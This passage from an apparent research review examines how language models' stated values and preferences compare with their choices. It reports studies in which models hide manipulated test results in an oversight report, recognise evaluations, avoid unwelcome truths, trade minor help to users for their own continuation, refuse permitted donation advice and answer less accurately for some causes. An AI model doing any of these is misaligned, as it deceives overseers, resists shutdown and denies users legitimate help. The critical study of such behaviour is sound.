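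Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a much larger comparison on seven models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For each value in each setting, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. Each model rated its agreement with the value and, in a separate prompt, chose between the two actions, which gave 7,392 comparisons per model.

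The rating and the action disagreed in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between. The headline score makes the gap look larger. It is an F1 score, which here ignores every case where the model endorsed the value in both tasks. If the model rejected the value in both tasks $b$ times and contradicted itself $m$ times,

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

F1 scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Models endorse most of the values, so the F1 formula leaves out most of the agreement. Ranking the models by F1 also gives a different order from ranking them by share of contradictions, since GPT-4o-mini has the highest F1 score but only the fourth-lowest share of contradictions.

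Even so, the ratings were of little use for predicting the actions. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that GPT-4o-mini chose the action that rejected the value about 16% of the time, so always predicting the action that expressed the value would be wrong in about 16% of cases. Predictions based on the ratings would be wrong in 15.5%.

Faulty test items may explain some of the contradictions. Human annotators judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions to be correct. In one example, a model rejected "social power" as a value in the workplace in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues see this choice as a risk to human autonomy, but most managers also do these things.

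### Ranking values by the dilemmas they win

Ranking values requires cases in which they conflict. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 short questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 dilemmas, and used 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results. Exposing this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model must decide whether to obscure the truth in its oversight report.

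Claude also listed the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes, which Chiu and colleagues had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For example, exposing the manipulation might be classed under truthfulness and hiding it under protection. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and the researchers used these results to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

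They compared this ranking with one from 1,200 general questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. The questions covered every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in the dilemmas. The correlations are better read as a failure to find any relationship than as evidence of a negative one, because two unrelated rankings of 16 items would correlate more strongly than ±0.26 about a third of the time.

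Chiu and colleagues consider dilemmas a more reliable source than stated rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's rankings from dilemmas agreed at 0.76 across five kinds of context, while its stated rankings agreed at 0.55 across five wordings. The figures for GPT-4o were closer, at 0.69 and 0.63.

But the dilemma rankings could be consistent without reflecting the values they name. A value's rating depends on which actions Claude linked it to. If privacy usually supported the cautious action and creativity the risky one, a model that always chose caution would rank privacy high and creativity low, even if it gave no weight to either. The published results fit this pattern. All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. When models chose an action that Claude had linked to creativity, it was 2.89 times as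 likely to involve power-seeking as their other choices. The hotel study's method, which estimated a weight for each feature while accounting for the others, would help separate a concern for privacy from general caution.

General caution can't explain every difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help about a student's home life. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, and the other two did not.

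The ranking of values also depended on who was affected. Across ten models, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans rather than other AIs, while truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. A single list of priorities averages over these differences. Letting models reason more hardly changed their rankings.

### Letting the model answer "it depends"

The general questions in Chiu and colleagues' study forced the model to pick a value, even if it had no general preference between, say, privacy and learning. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same values and dilemmas, but in some conditions also offered "equal" and "it depends" as answers. These neutral answers were left out of the rankings.

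| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for most models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the general questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so much of the original gap came from how researchers had asked for its values. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions. Discarding that many answers should normally make a ranking noisier and lower the correlation, so the increase suggests that many of the forced answers had been arbitrary.

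This makes the earlier gaps harder to interpret as a failure to act on values. Gu and colleagues had already encountered this problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to about 84% of their general questions despite instructions to pick one side, and they dropped the model from their comparison. It also had the lower of the two correlations that Chiu and colleagues published.

Question wording may also have contributed to the improvement. Mahajan and colleagues asked which value should take priority when two conflict, while none of Chiu and colleagues' five wordings mentioned a conflict. A question about conflict is closer to what the dilemmas test. If the forced-choice baseline kept the older wordings, the improvement reflects both the new answers and the new question.

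The last row of the table does not show that models abandon their values when they are free to, because the correlation in this condition is unreliable, as Mahajan and colleagues accept. Gemma 3 4B called the two actions equal in about 70% of the dilemmas, and variants of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. The study excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model that was neutral 99% of the time would leave only 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas for ranking 16 values, so its ranking would be mostly noise.

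A forced choice makes more sense for the dilemmas than for the general questions. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, but an agent that has found manipulated results will either report them or not. It might also ask a person what to do, but neither version of the dilemmas offers that option. When neutral answers were allowed only for the general questions, the two rankings also agreed more closely in more capable models. The rank correlation between agreement and capability was 0.58 across 16 models, though the linear correlation of 0.42 was not statistically significant.

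The answer format can affect which values rank highest as well as how noisy the ranking is. Mahajan and colleagues report that in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2025), models favored "protective" values when they had to choose between two options and shifted toward "personal" ones when they didn't. Liu and colleagues also tried to steer models by ranking values in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Agreement with the requested ranking rose by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

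Mahajan and colleagues told each model to always follow the higher value in its own stated ranking of 16 values. This rarely brought the models' choices closer to their rankings, and Claude models consistently did worse. The models may have failed to follow the instruction, but they also had to work out which values supported each action. If a model treated a dilemma as a matter of respect and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labeled it as one of privacy, the model could follow its ranking and still lower the measured agreement.

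### Beliefs and the costs of error

A model's choice in a dilemma can also depend on what it believes about the facts. A model that hides the manipulated results may value patients' lives above honesty, or may think the treatment is likely to work. Yamin and colleagues separate values from beliefs by asking a model for both the probability of illness and a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. They then estimate how heavily its decisions weigh a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

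The logic is easiest to see without deferral or noise. Let $p$ be the probability of illness, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Diagnosing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and ruling the illness out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The model should diagnose when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN} \quad\text{and so when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

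If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for diagnosing a patient is an illness probability of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. An observer who sees a model start diagnosing patients once it puts their chance of illness above 20% can therefore infer that it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

That inference assumes the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose it always acts on twice the reported odds. When it reports 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, it acts on odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. If it switches decisions at that point, it treats a missed illness as only twice as bad. Its reports and decisions are the same in both cases.

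Deferral adds a second cutoff but doesn't solve the problem. The two columns below describe models that give the same reports and make the same decision for every patient. In both, a false alarm has a loss of 1.

| | Acts on the reported probability | Acts on twice the reported odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out illness below | 12.5% | 22% |
| Diagnoses illness above | 50% | 67% |
| Cost of a missed illness | 4 | 1.5 |
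| Cost of deferring | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities affect their estimates. Random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks address random errors but not a consistent understatement like the one in the table. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a patient's true condition helps predict the decision once the reported probability is known. If it does, the model used information that isn't reflected in its report. A model acting on doubled odds would also pass this test, because the reported probability still determines the probability it acts on.

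When Yamin and colleagues added the model's reported probability to the decision prompt, the model deferred less, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. They conclude that mentioning a probability changes the model's preferences. The result is also consistent with the original decisions never having relied on the reported probability, since repeating a number the model was already using should have made little difference.

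### Fitted, reported and requested costs

The patients came from four sources: hospital heart records, a US health survey covering diabetes, and two clinician-specified models for fever and persistent crying in children. Yamin and colleagues calculated how often each language model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given the model's probabilities and a set of costs. The table first uses the fitted costs, then the costs that the language model proposed, either in general or for the individual patient.

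| Model | Fitted costs | Proposed in general | Proposed for the patient | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions fairly well, but the percentages need a baseline. A model that deferred on every patient would score 100%, because a low enough cost of deferring explains that policy perfectly. Yamin and colleagues note that models almost always deferred in some settings. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions, while the costs the model proposed matched none. This would happen if the model deferred nearly every time but its proposed costs favored a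 diagnosis. Comparing each score with the percentage of cases in which the model made its most common decision would show how much the fitted costs improve on that baseline.

GPT-5 with high reasoning got a perfect score, but it could have done so just by applying fixed cutoffs to the probability printed in the prompt.

All four models proposed a higher cost for missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately describe the costs behind their own decisions. But their prompt asked what the costs *should* be in a clinical decision system. A doctor could answer that question sincerely and still practice differently, without being mistaken about her own habits.

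The two prompts also presented deferral differently. In the decision prompt, the model deferred by answering "No" when asked whether it could make a decision, which sounds like a question about confidence. In the prompt asking it to propose costs, deferring meant sending the patient for further testing. The gap is good evidence that the costs a model recommends are a poor guide to its decisions, but weaker evidence about its self-knowledge. Asking the model to predict which patients it would diagnose would test its self-knowledge more directly.

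Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale: if the fitted cost ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms starts at 1 and the target is 4, a new ratio of 2 is halfway there, and anything from about 3.0 to 5.3 counts as on target. Most ratios moved in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

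When a line in the prompt told the models which trade-off to make, DeepSeek R1 shifted in the wrong direction most often. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to shift too little, and Llama 4 Scout to shift too far. The models were still fairly consistent after the instruction, with newly fitted costs matching between 74% and 77% of their decisions. But those costs were often not the ones the instruction called for, so a hospital could not rely on a line in the prompt to set the trade-off it wanted.

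The fitted costs helped predict how much an instruction would improve decisions. Predictions that assumed the model would adopt the requested costs exactly had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Using the costs fitted after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91, but those costs come from the same decisions whose improvement they were used to predict. The effect of giving models the correct probabilities was harder to predict. Predictions that assumed the model's costs would stay the same had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements.

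### Is a described case close enough?

None of these decisions affected a real patient. Wang and colleagues objected that Gu and colleagues' trolley problem involved no real choice, and their objection also applies to the diagnoses and the AI dilemmas. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two prepared actions may oversimplify real decisions, and they recommend letting models write their own actions and respond over several turns.

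A natural reply is that AI agents also receive their real tasks as text. An agent overseeing a clinical trial would read about manipulated results and respond in writing, as the models did in Chiu and colleagues' dilemma. The software around the model determines whether its report reaches a real person. If the text were identical in the dilemma and the real task, the model could not treat them differently.

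This is a good reply to the claim that scenario choices tell us nothing about agents, but the text an agent sees at work is seldom identical to the text of a dilemma. The dilemma states the conflict in a paragraph and asks for a decision. A working agent might have to spot the altered results among thousands of lines of data, realize that it could report them, and follow through. It could fail at any of these steps without weighing truthfulness against protection. The neat presentation may also reveal that the case is a test. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Researchers could check how much these differences matter by planting the same conflict in an agent's ordinary working files and comparing its actions with the answer it gives to the dilemma.

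## Experiments in which the model must do what it chooses

Economists who run choice experiments usually give people what they pick. If a volunteer only has to say whether she would take $10 or a bet on a coin flip, a careless answer has no consequences for her. Hypothetical answers also differ systematically from choices with real money. If the experimenter actually hands over the $10 or flips the coin, a false answer can leave her with the option she likes less. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible because answering truthfully is in the chooser's interest.

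In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the chosen task takes the place of the money. They argue that having to do the task also makes it less of a problem if a model recognizes a test, because its choice still has a consequence and the answer a tester would want is far from obvious.

An economist can assume that people want $10, but nobody knows in advance whether a model cares which of two tasks it does. If it doesn't, having to do the task it chooses gives it no more reason to choose carefully than a hypothetical question would. Consistent choices don't show that the model cares, because models also choose consistently when their answers have no consequences.

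A model also gains less than a person does from choosing a shorter task. Someone who picks the shorter of two lists has more time for other things, but when a model finishes the shorter list, the conversation ends and it can't use the saved tokens for anything else.

### Long lists and short ones

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three of the six tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically). The other three were creative (writing crossword clues, inventing joke meanings for acronyms and composing metaphors). Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

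Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for how often a model chose the shorter version at each length in tokens, and averaged it over the lengths the model usually produced. They subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones, so a model that chose the shorter version in 80% of the tedious choices and 45% of the creative ones would have a gap of 0.35. A model that favored shorter outputs regardless of the task would choose them at similar rates for both, so its gap would be near zero. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, which the researchers call tedium aversion.

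But the tedious tasks also have right answers, and models had to give them without showing their working. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time will get a list of 80 entirely right 45% of the time, and a list of 160 only 20% of the time. Writing metaphors doesn't carry this risk, because a metaphor can be bad but not incorrect. A model trained to be accurate might therefore favor the short list without any aversion to tedium. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word many times.

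The gap grew with capability. Its correlation with a standard index of model intelligence was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among the nine that never do. The trend depends partly on Google's Gemini models. Without them, the correlation across the remaining models falls to 0.49, which is borderline significant, and the rank correlation of 0.40 is not significant. Wang and colleagues still call this a clear trend, which seems too strong. If the trend is real, it is some evidence against the explanation from accuracy, since more capable models make fewer mistakes on long lists.

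### Questions with unwelcome answers

In a second experiment, the researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 questions based on the models' own writing. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories and answered the one it picked. Among the Quora questions, models favored explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 Elo points.

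To find out which features of a question mattered, Wang and colleagues had the models label a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features. They then estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, converts some of these effects into choice probabilities.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often models would pick it over a similar question without the feature |
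|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| Honest answer unwelcome to the asker | −310 | 14% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| High potential to help | +204 | 76% |

Someone who asks whether she is too old to become a professional dancer would presumably not welcome an honest answer. All 20 models avoided questions that they had labeled as ones where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and suggest that models that no longer flatter users may instead avoid answering when the truth would be unflattering.

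The choices don't quite establish that. No model stayed silent in this experiment. Each passed over a question because the prompt offered another, whereas a chatbot's user normally asks one question and gets an answer to it. To test separately whether models soften or evade the unwelcome answers when they have no alternative, researchers could assign those questions and grade the answers for candor.

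Another weakness is that the main analysis explains each model's choices using that model's own labels, so a model that found a question off-putting for some other reason might both label it uncomfortable and avoid it. The overall pattern held when the researchers instead used the most common label among all 20 models, although the effects estimated from the two sets of labels correlated at only 0.64.

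### Topics from the models' own writing

Nearly every model ranked the 20 added questions highest, often by hundreds of Elo points. To create them, Wang and colleagues first asked each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted. An automated labeler described 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then turned essays into casual questions that might have prompted them. For example, an essay on mycology became a question about what makes fungi so special.

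Wang and colleagues call these leisure questions because they lead to the kind of text that models produce without instructions. But a model assigns a high probability to such text by construction, so it might favor these questions because their answers are familiar.

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so a preference explained by familiarity is no less real. But a preference for familiar questions and a preference for leisure questions predict different choices. If familiarity is the cause, a model should also favor dull questions with stock answers, and a little extra training on an arbitrary topic should make it favor questions about that topic. In open-weight models, researchers could also measure how probable each answer was and add that to the 15 features. If the preference for leisure questions then disappeared, familiarity would be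 the better explanation.

The name "leisure" is also broader than what the essays show. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with web access and a computer terminal, the models no longer behaved alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A model's free-time activities therefore depend on the tools it has, and questions based on these sessions would have been quite different from questions based on the essays.

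### Preferences between jobs

The last set of choices came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Wang and colleagues took 20 tasks from each of nine industry sectors, and each model chose between 720 pairs of tasks from different sectors. The model then started work on the task it had chosen, and the researchers cut it off after 300 tokens to save money. It had no warning, so the cutoff shouldn't have affected its choice.

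Models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also near the bottom. They may have been responding to missing files rather than to the sector. Some tasks rely on reference files that the prompt mentioned but did not include, even though it told the model to begin work immediately. A sector with many such tasks could rank low because the model lacked the material it needed. Comparing tasks that need files with tasks that don't, within each sector, would test this.

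Models' rankings were less similar for jobs than for questions. For a typical pair of models, the correlation was 0.79 for rankings of question categories and 0.53 for rankings of job sectors. Correlations were lower for individual questions (0.63) and individual tasks (0.46). A few pairs of models had unrelated or even slightly opposed rankings of sectors. On the job tasks, models of similar strength tended to have similar rankings.

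More capable models made circular choices between questions less often (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51), consistent with what Mazeika and colleagues found for hypothetical choices. The evidence that more capable models also make fewer circular choices between jobs is weak. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from no trend. They still prefer the figures for all models. But if position bias causes the circular choices, the trend across all models reflects how models read a prompt with two long job descriptions more than how settled their job preferences are.

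### Does training explain these preferences?

Wang and colleagues also apply their argument about training to the models' tedium aversion and ranking of jobs. They point out that developers want models that will do tedious work, since customers will pay for it, and that nobody has an obvious reason to reward a dislike of real estate.

This argument doesn't rule out training as the cause, because training can produce a disposition that no developer intended. People who rate a chatbot's answers may mark down the ones they didn't want to hear, and a model trained on those ratings could come to avoid questions that call for such answers. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that this kind of training made sycophancy less visible without eliminating it.

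Training text can also shift a model's choices without rewarding any of them. *Social Priors* trained copies of the same model on sets of documents that differed mainly in the motives they attributed to chatbot users. In a simulated trust game, the copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent less money to strangers than the copies trained on documents about helpful ones. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. An aversion to real estate could have a similar source, such as the way people write about estate agents online.

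To establish where a preference came from, researchers would have to intervene in training like this, or give the same choices to versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. If a preference for leisure questions was present before any training on human ratings, that would be evidence that the ratings did not cause it, though it would still come from the training text.

### What Anthropic measures on Claude

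Anthropic tests the preferences of its models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a section on task preferences. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger set of choices than Wang and colleagues used. Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, most of them based on what people actually ask Claude to do, and added some harmful requests and some that let the model explore topics of its choosing. The model saw two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred. Each task went through 50 rounds, for about 90,000 comparisons in a full run.

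Another model scored every task on seven scales, of which helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted Claude's choices. Mythos Preview favored difficult tasks more strongly than Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did, and it was the only one of the four that clearly favored tasks that gave it more freedom to act. All four models ranked harassment, sabotage and hacking lowest. Haiku 4.5 ranked debugging and proofs highest, while Mythos Preview ranked ethical dilemmas, introspection and inventing languages highest.

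Anthropic followed up on Mythos Preview's preference for inventing languages by varying the task. The preference was just as strong for constructing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology, but it weakened when the task was only to make a simple vocabulary list. This suggests that the model was responding to complexity and novelty. The evidence is stronger than a correlation between labels and choices because only one aspect of the task changed.

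The card also gives evidence on whether having to do the task matters. In one variation, Anthropic reworded the question casually and did not ask the model to complete its choice. In others, it said that other agents would do the leftover tasks, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The rankings all correlated with the standard one at between 0.73 and 0.89, so removing the requirement to do the task didn't change the ranking much more than rewording the question did. The correlation fell to 0.48 when Anthropic asked which task would be most *helpful*. Mythos Preview, for instance, chose to design an artwork about an animal's senses rather than a low-cost water filter, though it described the filter as more useful.

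Another result in Anthropic's card gives less support than that one for using hypothetical questions in place of consequential ones. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, assessed two earlier versions of the model and found that its reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent. Among harmless tasks, though, these reports only weakly predicted the tasks it went on to choose. The model tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, then did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

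Harmful tasks may account for much of the difference. Suppose 8% of the tasks are harmful, and two rankings place them four standard deviations below the rest. If the rankings correlate at 0.3 among the harmless tasks, they will correlate at 0.68 overall. Anthropic's figures cover a set that includes harmful requests, so they could be high mainly because the model ranks sabotage last in every version of the question. Harmful tasks wouldn't explain why Anthropic found a preference for difficult tasks and Eleos did not. The two used different versions of the model and may have used quite different tasks. Until someone reruns both tests on the same model, it remains uncertain whether Mythos Preview prefers difficult tasks.

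Eleos also let the model decline tasks. Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but turned down many of these tasks when told the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks. Letting the model decline seems more informative here than having it choose between two jobs, because it shows that the model will avoid some work altogether when nobody needs it.

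Task preferences can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card reported that Fable 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

### Points, pain and shutdown

A choice between two tasks shows which one a model prefers, but not how much it would give up to do that task. Several researchers have tried to measure this by attaching a penalty to an option and increasing it. If the model switches to the other option once the penalty reaches a certain level, that level shows roughly how much it values the first option.

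In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had language models play a game in which the aim was to score points. In some versions, the highest-scoring option came with a penalty described as pain, and in others a lower-scoring option came with a reward described as pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity. In at least one version each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave up the highest score in most of their answers once the pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B's answers responded to intensity more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but usually chose points over pleasure, however intense the pleasure was.

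The pain and the points existed only in the prompt, so the models were choosing between descriptions, even though the choices were framed as a game. A model that has learned how people write about pain could produce a sensible threshold with nothing at stake. The flat refusals of Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 are equally hard to interpret. They could reflect an absolute priority on avoiding pain, or training that makes a model avoid anything described as harmful.

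In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck replaced pain with penalties that apply to AI systems, such as being shut down or deleted, losing computing hardware, having capabilities restricted and coming under closer oversight. The model tried to earn points but faced a penalty if it earned the maximum. More than half of the combinations of model and penalty showed no detectable structure. In some cases involving shutdown or deletion, the model's choices changed erratically as the threat grew. In others, including some involving oversight, they hardly changed.

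This could mean that the models have no stable attitude to being shut down, or that they didn't treat the threat as real, since a line in a prompt is weak evidence that anyone is about to delete a model. Wang and colleagues count these choices as stated preferences for a similar reason. An experimenter who wanted to make such threats honestly would have to carry them out, and could do so for only a few of the threatened outcomes.

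Ending the current conversation is one penalty that an experimenter can impose, but it seems to matter little to Claude. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked five models hypothetical questions about whether they would rather improve their own situation or give a user minor help, such as saving them a few hours. On average, the models chose to keep the conversation from ending rather than give minor help 27% of the time, but they chose the ability to form lasting relationships 88% of the time. Preventing harm counted for more than being helpful. Mythos Preview chose improvements over minor help 83% of the time, but chose them over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, only 12% of the time.

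These rates depend heavily on who seems to be asking. With a neutral question, Opus 4.6 chose improvements for itself over minor help 47% of the time. This rose to 80% when the prompt came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% when the prompt added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The models ranked in the same order under all three prompts, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any trade-off rate calculated for a single model.

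Even money inside a game may not work as a stake. In the trust game from *Social Priors*, a player starts with $10, and whatever it sends to another player triples before that player decides how much to return. After a record of ten generous exchanges with a chatbot user, the copies trained on exploitative users and those trained on helpful users both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. A player that wanted to finish with the most money would send nearly all of the $10 unless it was very cautious. The copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70, and those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60. Since the expected returns were almost the same, something other than the expected payoff must have produced much of the difference in what they sent.

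An experimenter can also build the consequences into an environment that the model moves through. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving around a virtual environment. They report robust correlations between the two, a more encouraging result than the one Eleos obtained for Mythos Preview. However, their second experiment found that perturbations generally changed the models' responses, although some specific kinds of consistency remained. A model's words and movements would also tend to agree if it remembered its earlier answers or inferred the environment's purpose. The strongest version of this test would therefore collect the model's statements and choices in separate contexts and give it an ordinary task to do while it chose where to go.

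## Whether elicited preferences predict other behavior

A model's forced choices show how it evaluates outcomes, but not whether it is motivated to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Signs of motivation would be taking more care over work that serves a high-ranked outcome, or promoting that outcome without being asked.

To test whether a model's preferences motivate its behavior, researchers elicit them in one setting, then give the model a different task in a fresh context, where its actions could promote or hinder one of the outcomes it ranked. If the ranking reflects a goal, it should predict those actions.

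### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models from two companies, anonymized as A to E. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked each model to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and converted its answers into Elo ratings. Each model's direct ranking of 36 of the recipients correlated with its ratings at 0.91 or 0.92.

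In separate conversations, a simulated user who had just won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. Ratings based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference ratings. When another user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the suggested amounts had correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the preferences.

These correlations are very high, but the model answers almost the same question in both settings. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world". Donors usually want to know that too, and the user with $100,000 told the model to give more to the more useful recipients. A model that answered both questions from the same general knowledge would produce these correlations without wanting any recipient to get the money.

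Refusals are more informative, because no prompt asked the models to refuse more often for some recipients than for others. In most of the study, the researchers made each answer begin with a statement of compliance. When they left this out, the models often declined to give donation advice, and a program repeated the question until it got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. For Model C, the fitted equation implies about nine more attempts than average when both recipients in a pair are one standard deviation below the mean, and about three fewer when both are one standard deviation above it.

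However, controversy could both lower a recipient's rank and make a model reluctant to recommend it. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. In refusals involving their most preferred quarter of recipients, models C, D and E said that donating is a personal decision 96–99% of the time. For the least preferred quarter, they gave this reason in 51–61% of refusals, and claims that they must stay neutral rose from 1–2% to 27–30%. Rating how controversial each recipient is would show whether preference predicts refusals among equally controversial recipients.

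### Doing better work for a preferred cause

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models answer more accurately when a correct answer benefits a recipient they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In each prompt, the user claimed to be on the last question of an online competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named recipient. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 recipients.

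The table gives the correlations with each model's preferences. A positive number means better advice, fewer refusals or higher accuracy for recipients the model prefers.

| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Did not refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Did not refuse |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
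| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The models' results are similar in the first two columns and differ in the last two. Only models B and C were significantly more accurate for recipients they preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and this negative correlation was significant on a smaller set of 3,270 questions. It also refused more often when the prize would go to a recipient it preferred.

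Even for Model C, the effect was tiny. Its accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rises with rank, and with thousands of questions per recipient, even a very small rise can be consistent.

Model C's refusals were more systematic. It was more likely to object that answering would be cheating when a less preferred recipient stood to receive the prize. If cheating were its only reason, it should have objected equally often for every recipient, so its stated reason does not fully explain when it refused.

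To see whether preferences affect performance on longer tasks, Slama and colleagues gave the models a command line, a programming tool and web search. The models worked on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The prompt said that competition organizers would donate up to $1,000 to a recipient, depending on how many tasks the user or the model solved. The recipient was one of the model's five favorites or one of its five least preferred. No model did significantly better for its favorites than for its least preferred recipients on either benchmark.

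This is weak evidence that agents ignore their preferences. Each model made 1,325 attempts on GAIA for its favorites and 1,325 for the others. If it solved about 70% of the tasks, that would be enough to detect a gap of around five percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap as small as Model C's on BoolQ would take roughly 90,000 attempts for each group, if the attempts are independent.

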